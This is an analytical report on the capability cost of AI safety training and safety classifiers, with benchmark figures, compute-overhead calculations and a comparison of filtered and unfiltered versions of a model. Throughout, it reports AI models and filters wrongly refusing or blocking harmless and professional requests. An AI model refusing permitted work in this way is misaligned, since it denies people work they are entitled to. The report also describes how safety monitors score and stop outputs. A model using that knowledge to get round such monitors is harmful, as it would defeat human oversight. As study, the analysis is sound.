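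After safety training, the model's unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, and its accuracy on a 200-problem mathematics test fell from 93.0% to 92.5%, a difference of one problem. When training did not pull the weights back toward their starting values, unsafe responses fell only to 13.8%, and accuracy fell further, to 91.5%. This was one training run on one model, and Latif and colleagues did not measure whether the model refused more harmless requests.

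The choice of safety examples can affect how much usefulness a model loses, even when the examples all concern the same subject. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) describes training a model to agree or disagree with statements about its personality. Training it only to reject undesirable traits gave the best balance of safety and usefulness. Training it on desirable traits, or on a mixture, protected equally well against attacks but reduced usefulness more. The paper suggests, as an interpretation rather than a result, that rejecting a bad trait requires a narrower change to the model.

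Developers can also start teaching safety during pre-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic text about well-behaved AI to the pre-training data had only a marginal effect on general capabilities. This teaches some safety before the final training stage, where much of the measured capability loss occurs, but the paper treats it as an addition to post-training, not a replacement.

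### When alignment makes a model more useful

Some alignment training clearly adds more capability than it removes. People preferred the full-sized InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 25% to 69% in one version of the test. For most users, these gains surely outweighed a 3-point drop in translation scores.

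However, this is evidence about training for helpfulness, not about refusals, as is the comparison that Leike cites. The same is true of the programming gains that Askell and colleagues found, because none of their sample conversations showed the assistant declining anything.

*SAVeR²* seems to offer more direct evidence, because its training included refusals and two of the models improved on average, but the gains are not convincing. The 14-billion-weight model improved by half a point, which is less than one extra correct answer on AIME24 would add. The safety training for both models also included mathematics and programming, so a fair comparison would train another copy of each model on the same material without the safety examples. The paper uses such a comparison in its theory, but its main tests compare the trained model with the starting one.

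Post-training as a whole therefore often makes a model more capable on balance, but the evidence that learning to refuse makes it more capable is weak. A company can get most of the gains in helpfulness however much safety training it decides to include.

### What accuracy scores leave out

The most important loss that these accuracy tests miss is that the model refuses harmless requests. In the *SAVeR²* study, the 7-billion-weight model wrongly refused 4.7% of harmless test requests before safety training and 47.7% afterward. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22.3% but lowered safety by about 3 points. The model with almost unchanged accuracy appears to be the one that refused 47.7%, because both have the same scores on two safety tests.

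Xie and colleagues found the same problem. Their starting model refused none of the harmless questions on XSTest, which are worded to look dangerous. After training on DirectRefusal or STAR-1, it refused about half. Training on only ten examples did not help, and with R1-ACT it raised wrong refusals from 19% to 56%. The full R1-ACT dataset contains both harmful and harmless requests, but the ten examples were all harmful, so the model learned to refuse without learning which requests to refuse.

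Training can also make a model's answers less varied. After safety training, Xie and colleagues' models relied heavily on stock phrases such as "I should not answer this question." Accuracy tests would not detect this loss of variety unless the phrases replaced correct answers, but it could matter for creative writing or brainstorming. In Ouyang and colleagues' data, open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of requests, while classification and question answering made up only about 18%.

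Another possible loss is *calibration*, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% sure. Results from Ouyang and colleagues hint at a problem. They had models choose between pairs of sentences that differed in the social group they mentioned, and measured how undecided the models were on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-3 scored 0.41, but only 0.24 after training on human demonstrations. The final InstructGPT, trained with pre-training text mixed in, again scored 0.41, though it was more certain than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful. The choices have no correct answer, so the test measures how certain the models were but not whether their certainty was justified.

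InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions that had a clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had told the people rating its answers to reward humility.

### From small open models to production models

Most of these measurements come from open models far smaller than those that leading companies sell, and larger models may lose less. Xie and colleagues trained models with 7 and 32 billion weights on DirectRefusal. On the three tests used for both, the smaller model lost an average of 47 points and the larger one 26. With rewritten examples, each lost about 9. Size seems to make less difference when the training is better.

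Other results show no clear benefit from size. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, ordinary training on safe answers lowered the IFEval scores of Qwen models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion weights by about 5, 3 and 7 points. The 671-billion-weight model in *SAVeR²* lost 1.3 points on MMLU, about as much as the smallest model in that study. This evidence is not enough to extrapolate to the largest commercial models.

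The difference in training process probably matters more than the difference in size. Academic studies often take a finished model and add one short round of safety training. Companies can mix safety examples with practice on other skills, test many versions, and discard those that lose too much capability. Huang and colleagues note that the final training stage of DeepSeek's R1 model aimed to improve helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning at the same time. Researchers who want to show that they can fix the loss of capability also have a reason to start with a procedure that causes a large one. Losses of 30 points are therefore a poor guide to how much capability commercial models lose.

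However, companies also hold their models to a stricter safety standard. Latif and colleagues found that three commercial models gave unsafe answers to 2.5–4.3% of the harmful requests in one benchmark, compared with about 55% for two small open reasoning models. Reaching such low rates may require more training than these experiments used and may cause more wrong refusals.

A laboratory could settle much of this by publishing general test scores for a finished model and its helpful-only counterpart. OpenAI has made at least one such counterpart, a version of GPT-4o described in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). OpenAI removed safety-related requests and refusals from the model's post-training data, then rewarded the model for answering every request. The paper compares misbehavior rather than skill, and finds that training on incorrect answers makes a model misbehave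 more widely with or without safety training. Even general scores for this pair would not perfectly isolate the effect of safety training on capability, because the helpful-only model received extra training to answer everything.

Based on the best 2026 results, a well-resourced developer can reasonably expect safety training to cost a model 0 to 2 points on general tests, with a larger loss on harmless questions that look dangerous. This estimate covers only the model's weights, so it excludes requests that a filter outside the model blocks.

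## Computing cost and false alarms of filters around a model

Unlike safety training, a safety classifier doesn't change the model's weights. Its drawbacks are that it uses extra computing on every request and blocks some harmless ones.

Developers accept the extra computation and false alarms because safety training often fails against *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a large set of jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model refused 14% of them with safety training alone and more than 95% with classifiers around it.

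### From a score to a blocked request

A filter of the kind that Sharma and colleagues built works like this:

1. An *input classifier* reads the user's request and scores how likely it is to be harmful.
2. If the score is below a threshold, the model begins to answer.
3. An *output classifier* reads the answer as it appears, one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and updates its own score.
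4. If that score passes a threshold at any point, the system stops the answer.

A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but blocks more harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds, discarded those that blocked too many harmless requests, and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks. The false-positive rate therefore depends partly on the thresholds the developer chooses, and changing them requires no new technology.

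*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. When asked to spot requests for help with cyberattacks, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6% of short attack requests and flagged 14.1% of harmless security questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the same instructions, missed 16.0% and flagged 6.7%. A small classifier that the researchers trained for the task matched the better figure on both tests, so the trade-off is not fixed. However, the classifier missed more attacks than either model in longer conversations.

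### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Most requests are harmless, so even a very low false-positive rate can produce more wrong blocks than right ones. Suppose a filter blocks 0.05% of harmless requests and 95% of harmful ones. It would block 500 out of a million harmless requests, and wrong blocks would outnumber right ones if there were fewer than about 526 harmful requests alongside that million.

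| Harmful requests per million harmless ones | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 500 | 2% |
| 100 | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 500 | 66% |

The filter would block equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests if about 526 requests per million, or one in 1,900, were harmful. The true rate of harmful requests involving weapons of mass destruction is probably far lower. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) summarizes a document in which Anthropic described five cases of scientists using Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. These five published cases suggest that serious harmful requests are rare, although they are not a count of all harmful requests.

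A filter can be worthwhile even when most of the requests it blocks are harmless. The filter in the first row of the table blocks about 53 harmless requests for every harmful one, so it is worth using if stopping one harmful request does more good than 53 wrong refusals do harm. This is plausible for requests about nerve gas, but much less so for requests for rude jokes.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

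Anthropic trained its classifiers on examples that a language model wrote from a *constitution*, a list of rules in ordinary language about which content to allow or block. The prototype was impractical because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, and its classifiers were as large as the model they guarded.

Sharma and colleagues built the improved classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and added many more examples of harmless content. These classifiers screened only for chemical weapons. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations.

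The 23.7% is an estimate from prices, not a measurement of processor use. Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,000 exchanges, which averaged 19,323 tokens of input and 607 tokens of output, and applied Anthropic's price list. At the time, a million tokens cost $3 for input and $15 for output on the guarded model, and $0.80 for input on the smaller model. The classifiers read both the input and the output, so the overhead is about

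(19,323 + 607) × 0.80 ÷ (19,323 × 3 + 607 × 15) = 23.8%,

which matches the published figure almost exactly. The calculation also shows how much the result depends on the traffic. Reading the long inputs accounts for 97% of the classifiers' cost. For a short exchange with 500 tokens each way, the overhead would be only about 9%. With classifiers as large as the guarded model, as in the prototype, it would be about 89% on the original traffic.

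Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), notes that the 0.38-point rise in refusals was not statistically significant, but that doesn't mean the rise was zero. The rise was 19 of the 5,000 conversations. A filter can only add refusals, so if Sharma and colleagues tested the same conversations and answers with and without it, chance cannot explain the extra 19, and the true rise is probably between 0.2 and 0.6 points.

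Covering only chemical weapons also helped keep false alarms down. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai was about 1.74%. At that rate, the filter would block roughly 17,400 requests per million, compared with 3,800 for the chemical-weapons version.

### A cheap probe in front of a larger classifier

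Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the computing cost by running the expensive classifier on only a small part of the traffic. As a model writes, it calculates internal values called *activations*, which it normally discards. A *probe* is a very small classifier that turns these values into a harm score. The new system works in three steps:

1. A probe scores every exchange while the model is answering.
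2. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a larger classifier reads the request and the answer together.
3. The system averages the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45, and blocks the exchange if the result is too high.

The probe takes little compute because it reuses what the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations, or 21,000 times as many.

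The system ran on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries, or about 500 in a million. The probe can raise false alarms often because each one uses some computing but doesn't block the user.

The paper compares four systems. A "serious weakness" in the table is an attack that got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

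| System | Computing, relative to the last generation | Refusals on live traffic | Serious weaknesses per million test queries (number found) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 (13) |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 (2) |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 (5) |
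| Probe first, larger classifier if needed | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 (1) |

The cost of a two-stage system is roughly

cost of the first stage + share passed on × cost of the second stage.

In the third system, the first classifier uses about a third as much compute as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic, so the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of what the second would use alone. In the fourth, the probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, so the total is about 0.055. This reduction by a factor of nearly eight matches the fall from 27.8% to 3.5% in the table.

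The robustness figures are based on few discoveries. If the newest system had been as weak as the previous generation, testers would have expected to find about four serious weaknesses in their 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The new system is probably stronger, but the test can't show by how much. The result does make it unlikely that Anthropic used less computing by accepting a much weaker filter.

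### Reconciling the two sets of figures

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an overhead of about 1% for the new system, while the table lists 3.5%. The table's figure is a share of the older filter's overhead, not of the model's computation. If the older filter added 23.7%, the new one adds 3.5% of that, or about 0.8%, which is close to Anthropic's figure. The match is only approximate because the "last generation" system in the second paper used a smaller output classifier than the system in the first.

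Anthropic calculated the 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4, an expensive model. The larger classifier costs the same to run with any model, so it adds a higher percentage to the cost of a cheaper one. Sonnet 4.5, the model in the month-long trial, sold for a fifth of Opus 4's price per token, so its overhead could well be a few percent.

The refusal figures are harder to compare because they measure different things, although Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop.

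| | First paper: 0.38 points | Second paper: 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Rise in refusals compared with the unfiltered model | All queries that the filter flags |
| Unit | Conversations | Queries |
| Subject | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Sample | 5,000 conversations | A month of traffic |

The difference in units alone could explain much of the gap. If a conversation contains five queries and each has a 0.05% chance of a false alarm, about 0.25% of conversations will contain one. But the new figure covers a broader subject, which makes it more impressive. The fairest comparison is within the second paper, where the refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, although the models and dates differ there too. The two intermediate systems refused less often than the final one, so the last large reduction in computing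 may have come with slightly more false alarms.

The 0.05% figure also covers only weapons of mass destruction, so it is not comparable with the launch figure for Claude Fable (under 5% of sessions), whose safeguards cover cybersecurity as well.

### Disclosures from other developers

Google's results point to a similarly low computing cost. Kramár and colleagues estimate that a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same screening. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash only when the probe's result was uncertain gave fewer errors than using Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide. Kramár and colleagues note that screening every request with a comparably capable model could double the cost of a system. In that case, the combined filter would add about 2%. Google now uses probes of this kind in Gemini, but the errors were measured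 on test sets, not live traffic.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports an even smaller slowdown for Beam, a model from Reflection AI. With 64 people using the system at once, a probe reduced its output by 0.6%. However, this figure leaves out the cost of the additional processor that ran the probe. If Beam otherwise needed eight processors, the extra one would add an eighth to the hardware.

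Beam's probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a large language model that read the text caught 72.7%. Alfano and colleagues set the probe to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations that are difficult to classify. That rate is not comparable to Anthropic's 0.05%, which is for ordinary traffic that is much easier to classify.

OpenAI uses a similar design. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards for that family of models as the company's most robust yet. According to NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, the safeguards include classifiers that read the model's activations and pause an answer while a second check determines whether it should continue. A fast topic classifier also picks out conversations about biology or hacking for a slower model to judge. The pause can delay a harmless answer even if the system doesn't block it. Comparable figures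 for the computing power these safeguards use and their false positives do not seem to be public.

### Tests of over-refusal

Researchers without access to a company's traffic rely on tests like XSTest, whose 250 handwritten questions include how to kill a computer process. Models often fail such questions because they react to a single alarming word. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) describes a larger successor, OR-Bench, with 80,000 harmless prompts in ten categories.

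Current models do well on these tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gave six models 5,914 harmless prompts from over-refusal benchmarks and found the classic suites "close to saturated", so they hardly distinguish between models any more. The study also recorded blocks by the companies' own filters separately from refusals by the models. Without that separation, a test can't show whether a developer should retrain the model or adjust the filter.

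Scores also depend on how researchers identify refusals. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compared searching for phrases such as "I cannot" with using Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, on XSTest. The classifier usually found fewer refusals in fine-tuned models. It is unsuitable for detecting refusals because it classifies answers by whether they are safe, and a refusal is safe. But searching for phrases misses refusals with unusual wording.

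A perfect score on XSTest is also weak evidence about a filter. If a system refuses none of 250 questions, its true refusal rate on such questions could still be as high as 1.2% at 95% confidence, which is 24 times the rate Anthropic reports on live traffic. OR-Bench is large enough to detect rarer errors, but its prompts are written to look suspicious, so its scores do not show how often ordinary users are refused.

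Reducing false refusals does not have to harm a model's other skills. *Refuse without Refusal* reworded the refusals in the training data for this purpose and found almost no difference on six general benchmarks. It is usually harder to reduce false refusals without letting more harmful requests through. In one set of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

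### Losses concentrated in one profession

A low average can hide a high rate in a small field. If a profession sends a share w of all requests, the rate at which a filter blocks its requests can be as high as the average rate divided by w. An average of 0.05% allows the following:

| Profession's share of all requests | Highest possible block rate for that profession |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 5% |
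| 0.1% | 50% |

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a chemist who sends 20 requests a day would have one wrongly blocked every day, while someone who sends the same number at the average rate would have one blocked every 100 days.

The first Constitutional Classifiers affected chemistry much more than other subjects. Sharma and colleagues tested them on 1,000 chemistry queries from real users. The model refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase in refusals they caused in general traffic. They also wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry exam questions in MMLU but 26% of the graduate-level ones in GPQA, which are the kind a working chemist might ask.

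Larger classifiers raised fewer false alarms while catching as many attacks, so a developer can reduce false alarms by using more computing power, or save computing power by accepting more false alarms. Probes that need little computing power may raise more false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than larger classifiers did, although the filter's second stage can correct some of these errors.

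Google's tests show the same pattern in computer security:

| Classifier | Ordinary coding requests flagged | Harmless security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Google's selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 25.5% |

Kramár and colleagues deliberately accept this difference. Their overall score for comparing classifiers counts one extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic as much as 25 extra points on harmless security questions. This weighting makes sense for a service whose users mostly ask about other things, but it leaves security professionals with most of the false alarms.

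In biology, the losses from refusals can be large enough to change which model is most useful. SecureBio, an organization that tests AI models on biology, found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused 35–90% of its questions on human pathology and molecular biology. On the questions they answered, both scored higher than a newer model SecureBio was evaluating. A model that refuses half of all questions and answers 80% of the rest correctly gets 40% right overall.

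In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a post on the blog bede.im, a researcher asked several models how a laboratory method removes human DNA from patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. All the others answered, including freely downloadable models that an expert graded above the older Opus 5. This was only one question, but it shows that a blocked researcher may switch to a model without the filter.

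Professionals can't always avoid being wrongly refused by explaining who they are. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* tested small models for use in criminal law, where harmless work often involves descriptions of violence and other crimes. Stating a legal authority made the models refuse more, and the paper cites a similar result for authorized work in cybersecurity. These are refusals by the models themselves, but a filter that reads the same text could make the same mistake.

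Safeguards can block misuse in a field without blocking much legitimate work. In tests by LatchBio, a biology software company, several models with strict safeguards also refused harmless tasks such as designing cancer vaccines, but Grok 4.6 detected malicious requests without refusing any harmless ones. Developers can also screen users instead of their questions. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 for the life sciences, not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, and relies mainly on restricting who can use it to prevent misuse.

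## One model with and without safeguards: Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Claude Fable is the public version of Anthropic's strongest model. It differs from the restricted version, Claude Mythos, only in its filters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which reports tests of the first version, confirms that the two have the same weights. Any difference beyond chance between their scores on the same test under the same conditions therefore comes from the filters.

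The comparison of Fable and Mythos isolates the capability lost to filters better than any other published one, but it doesn't measure any skill that both versions lost in safety training. Outsiders can't repeat it without access to Mythos, so all the paired scores come from Anthropic.

Anthropic ran its Mythos benchmarks with the safeguards off, but customers may get a version with some of them on. Under the plans Anthropic announced at launch, for example, biologists would get a version without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cybersecurity filters. The difference between the Fable and Mythos scores therefore measures the full effect of the filters, which can be larger than the difference between the two products for a particular customer.

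### What the filters cover and where blocked requests go

When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its new filters covered four areas:

- *Cybersecurity*, including most steps of an attack on a computer system as well as the writing of *exploits*, programs that take advantage of a security flaw.
- *Biology and chemistry*. Anthropic chose to divert most requests in these fields, not just those about weapons.
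- *Distillation*, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model.
- *Frontier AI development*, such as building the software for pre-training or designing AI chips.

Anthropic has since adjusted the settings, but cybersecurity and biology are still the main areas.

Anthropic's own apps passed flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, but the programming interface (API) that companies use to build Fable into their own software refuses them by default and returns a code for the reason. Developers can then resend the request to another model or turn on automatic fallback. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, API customers still have to set up the fallback themselves. Most apps now send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to the newer Opus 5.

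These settings can affect a benchmark score more than the filter's accuracy does. A blocked question still gets an answer if fallback is on, and that answer is often correct, but if fallback is off, the tester has to count the question as a failure or leave it out.

### The paired scores

Anthropic has published scores both with and without safeguards for only a few tests. The scores below come from the system card for version 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, and the product page for version 5.2.

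| Version | Test | Mythos | Fable | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | SWE-bench Verified | 95.5 | 95.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | SWE-bench Pro | 80.3 | 80.0 | 0.3 |
| 5 | OSWorld-Verified | 85.0 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0 | 84.3 | 3.7 |
| 5 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 45 | 42 | 3 |
| 5.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 60.9 | 55.8 | 5.1 |
| 5.2 | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 75.3 | 74.6 | 0.7 |

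The filters barely lower scores on the SWE-bench tests, where the model fixes problems in existing software, and on OSWorld-Verified, where it operates a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard. They lower scores by 3 to 5 points on Terminal-Bench, the command-line test.

The Terminal-Bench losses are large compared with the lead over Opus models that buyers pay for. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Mythos 5 beat it by 5.3 points and Fable 5 by only 1.6, so the filters removed about 70% of the newer model's lead. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the filters removed about 59% of version 5.1's lead over Opus 5, which scored 52.3.

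The difference between the version 5.1 scores has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so this result alone is compatible with a true loss of anywhere from almost zero to 10 points. Paddo calls the gap real because each score has a standard error of about two points, but this overlooks that the errors of both scores affect the difference. Fable scored lower than Mythos in all three Terminal-Bench comparisons, which is stronger evidence that the loss is real.

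The tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 cover fields such as physics simulation, formal proofs, computational biology and the performance of graphics processors. Paddo notes that none of these is cybersecurity and concludes that users lost five points on work the filters were never meant to affect. Anthropic's explanation, which paddo quotes, largely supports this conclusion by attributing the gap to tasks where "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened." The word "earlier" suggests that the test used an older filter than the one customers received, in which case 5.1 points may overstate the loss in the released product.

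The difference for version 5.2 is too small to distinguish from zero. It also doesn't show that the filters' effect on performance shrank between September and November, because Terminal-Bench-Science is a different set of tasks, drawn from scientific research.

### Why intercepted trials lost so much

Anthropic reports how often the filter intervened on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which allows an estimate of the loss in the affected trials. Fable attempted each of 89 tasks five times, or 445 trials in total. The filter intervened in 93 trials (20.9%), and Opus 4.8 finished the task in each of them.

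Suppose the filter had picked those trials at random, and Opus 4.8 had done as well on them as it does on the whole test. The expected loss would be

0.209 × (88.0 − 82.7) = 1.1 points,

and Fable would have scored 86.9. The actual loss was 3.7 points. If Fable did as well as Mythos in the trials without an intervention, the whole loss came from the other 20.9%, and the average loss in those trials was

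3.7 ÷ 0.209 = 17.7 points.

In other words, Fable failed about 16 more trials than Mythos, when random interception would have added about 5 failures.

One likely reason is that the filter intercepts work that resembles hacking, where Mythos 5 may have a much larger lead over Opus 4.8 than it has on other tasks. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 is far ahead of Opus 4.8 at developing exploits. To explain the whole loss, the lead would have to be about 18 points on the intercepted tasks and 2 points on the others. That is a large difference, but it has some independent support. Paddo reports that when users complained in July that Fable 5 had become less capable, an outside tester found that the weights were unchanged and that the filter was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

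The handover may also lower the score. Opus 4.8 took over partway through a task, with another model's files and plans and only the remaining time, whereas its score of 82.7 comes from trials it began itself. Anthropic could test this by having Opus 4.8 do the intercepted tasks from the beginning and comparing the results.

Chance could also account for much of the difference. If all the trials were independent, the 3.7-point loss would have a standard error of about 2.3 points, or 11 points per intercepted trial. The loss expected under random interception, 5.3 points per trial, is only slightly more than one standard error below the estimated 17.7. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because both versions attempted the same tasks, but the result is not precise enough to rule out random interception. The 17.7-point estimate suggests that intercepted work can lose more than the average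 gap between the two models.

The same calculation isn't possible for version 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, because Anthropic gives no interception rate there. The rate must have been at least about 5%, since each interception can remove at most one success.

### When an intervention counts as a zero

In some of its other scores, Anthropic counted an intervention as a complete failure. On OSWorld 2.0, which has longer computer tasks than OSWorld-Verified, both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 received a zero whenever the safeguards intervened. Anthropic acknowledges that this probably lowered their scores, but it published no Mythos score for comparison, so we don't know by how much.

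On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Anthropic reports that only Fable 5 received zeros for interventions, while Paddo's account applies them to both versions. The difference matters because Fable's score rose from 17.05% to 31.4% between the two versions, and some of this increase may come from the change in scoring. AutomationBench has no published Mythos score, so its results can't show how much of the increase came from a more capable model.

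For Toolathlon, which tests models on many different applications, Anthropic reports enough detail to put a limit on how much the filter could have lowered the score. Fable 5.1 succeeded in 77.8% of 324 trials. The filter passed 11 trials to Opus 4.8 and stopped another four, which counted as failures. Leaving out those four raises the success rate to about 78.8%. Opus 5 scored 80.6% with its filters off, so the stopped trials explain only about one point of the 2.8-point difference.

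A fallback rate also depends on what the tester counts. Anthropic had teams of Fable 5.1 agents rebuild programs for ProgramBench, with Opus 5 as the fallback model. Opus 5 completed at least one turn in 72% of the attempts, but less than 1% of all turns. Fable 5's 100% fallback rate on the same benchmark could mean that every task was briefly interrupted or that another model did nearly all the work.

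Long tasks give a filter more chances to intervene. If each turn independently had a 0.2% chance of triggering it, the filter would intervene in about 5% of 25-turn sessions and 33% of 200-turn sessions. Real turns are not independent, since a session about viruses is likely to trigger the filter repeatedly. Even so, an average over mostly short sessions will understate the rate for long ones. Anthropic says Fable 5's lead over its other models grows with the length and complexity of the task, so the users with the most to gain from Fable may also encounter the filter most often.

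### How outside testers scored Fable 5

Independent testers had to decide whether they were measuring the model or the product. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes their choices. The coding tool Claude Code recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model had done the work. Through the API, a blocked prompt produced no answer unless the tester turned on the fallback. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps some of its reasoning problems secret, at first declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have retained the prompts.

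#### Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, included the fallback answers in its scores. Fable 5 used the fallback on about 8% of the tasks in the company's Intelligence Index, mostly science questions, and still ranked first with a score of 64.9, 3.5% higher than Opus 4.8. If the filter had diverted tasks at random, this would have lowered Fable's score by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. The true loss may be several times larger if the filter diverted tasks where Fable had an unusually large advantage, as it may have done on Terminal-Bench.

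This score is a good guide for people who use Fable with fallback on for a similar mix of tasks. It is less useful for judging the underlying model, because two models contributed to it.

#### Vals AI

Vals AI, which tests models on tasks with economic value, published two sets of scores. One included the fallback answers from Opus 4.8, while the other counted every refusal as a failure.

| Test | With fallback answers | Refusals counted as failures | Difference (points) |
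|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% | 0.22 |
| GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% | 37.62 |

Counting refusals as failures moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th on the science test GPQA Diamond but barely changed its overall index. About 40% of the correct answers in the second-place GPQA score came from Opus 4.8. Vals AI also found that Fable refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

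The 38-point drop applies when there is no fallback, not to people using Anthropic's apps, who would see answers from Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 scored 94.1% on GPQA Diamond in Anthropic's own tests, less than a point above Fable's score with fallback. The test conditions differed, so the loss with fallback is only approximate, but it is clearly much smaller than 38 points. The same filter can therefore lower the score by about one point in an app and by 38 points in software whose developer has left the API on its default setting.

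GPQA Diamond is also a poor test of the remaining loss. Anthropic considers it saturated, meaning strong models already score so high that they are hard to tell apart. Opus 4.8 may answer exam questions almost as well as Fable but be noticeably worse at a research project that takes several days.

#### Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable outcomes, separated the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone from those that the filter diverted to Opus 4.8.

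| Tasks | Fable 5's pass rate |
|---|---|
| Completed by Fable alone | 22.8% |
| Diverted to Opus 4.8 | 17.6% |
| Combined | 22.0% |

The evaluators also reported that Fable refused about 35% of the tasks, but that figure does not fit the others. If 35% of tasks had the lower pass rate, the combined rate would be

0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6 = 21.0%,

not 22.0%. To get 22.0%, the diverted share would have to be

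(22.8 − 22.0) ÷ (22.8 − 17.6) = 0.15,

or about 15%. Rounding can change this only to between about 14% and 17%. One possible explanation is that 35% counts every task that triggered the filter at least once, while the pass rates average over repeated attempts. If the filter intervened in only some attempts at each task, 35% of tasks could correspond to 15% of attempts. The evaluators may also have weighted the tasks differently in the combined score.

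The 5.2-point difference between the first two rows may overstate or understate the loss from diversion, because the diverted tasks may have been easier or harder than the rest. Results from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Anthropic's filters don't affect, help to check this. GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable completed alone and 24.0% overall. If both models' figures cover the same tasks, GPT-5.5 must have passed about 24 to 25% of the diverted ones, which were therefore about as hard for it as the others, or slightly easier.

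By this comparison, Fable would probably have passed 23 to 24% of the diverted tasks without the filter, so the filter lowered its pass rate by about 6 points on those tasks and by one to two points over the whole test.

These results don't support the idea that taking over mid-task hurts Opus 4.8. Working alone, it passed 15.8% of the tasks that Fable completed without interruption, while 17.6% of the diverted tasks succeeded. The slight difference in difficulty could explain most of this gap, and Fable's work before the switch may also have helped. With pass rates this low, a few tasks could change the comparison, but the result makes the handover a less likely explanation for the large loss on Terminal-Bench.

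*Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that the safeguards make it impossible to measure Fable's capabilities directly. A score without the safeguards would describe a model the public can't use, and a score with them could become outdated whenever Anthropic adjusts the filters. Both objections are reasonable if the aim is to rank models. But measuring the capability cost requires both scores, and recording which filter version was running addresses the second objection.

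### The dispute over the 5% figure

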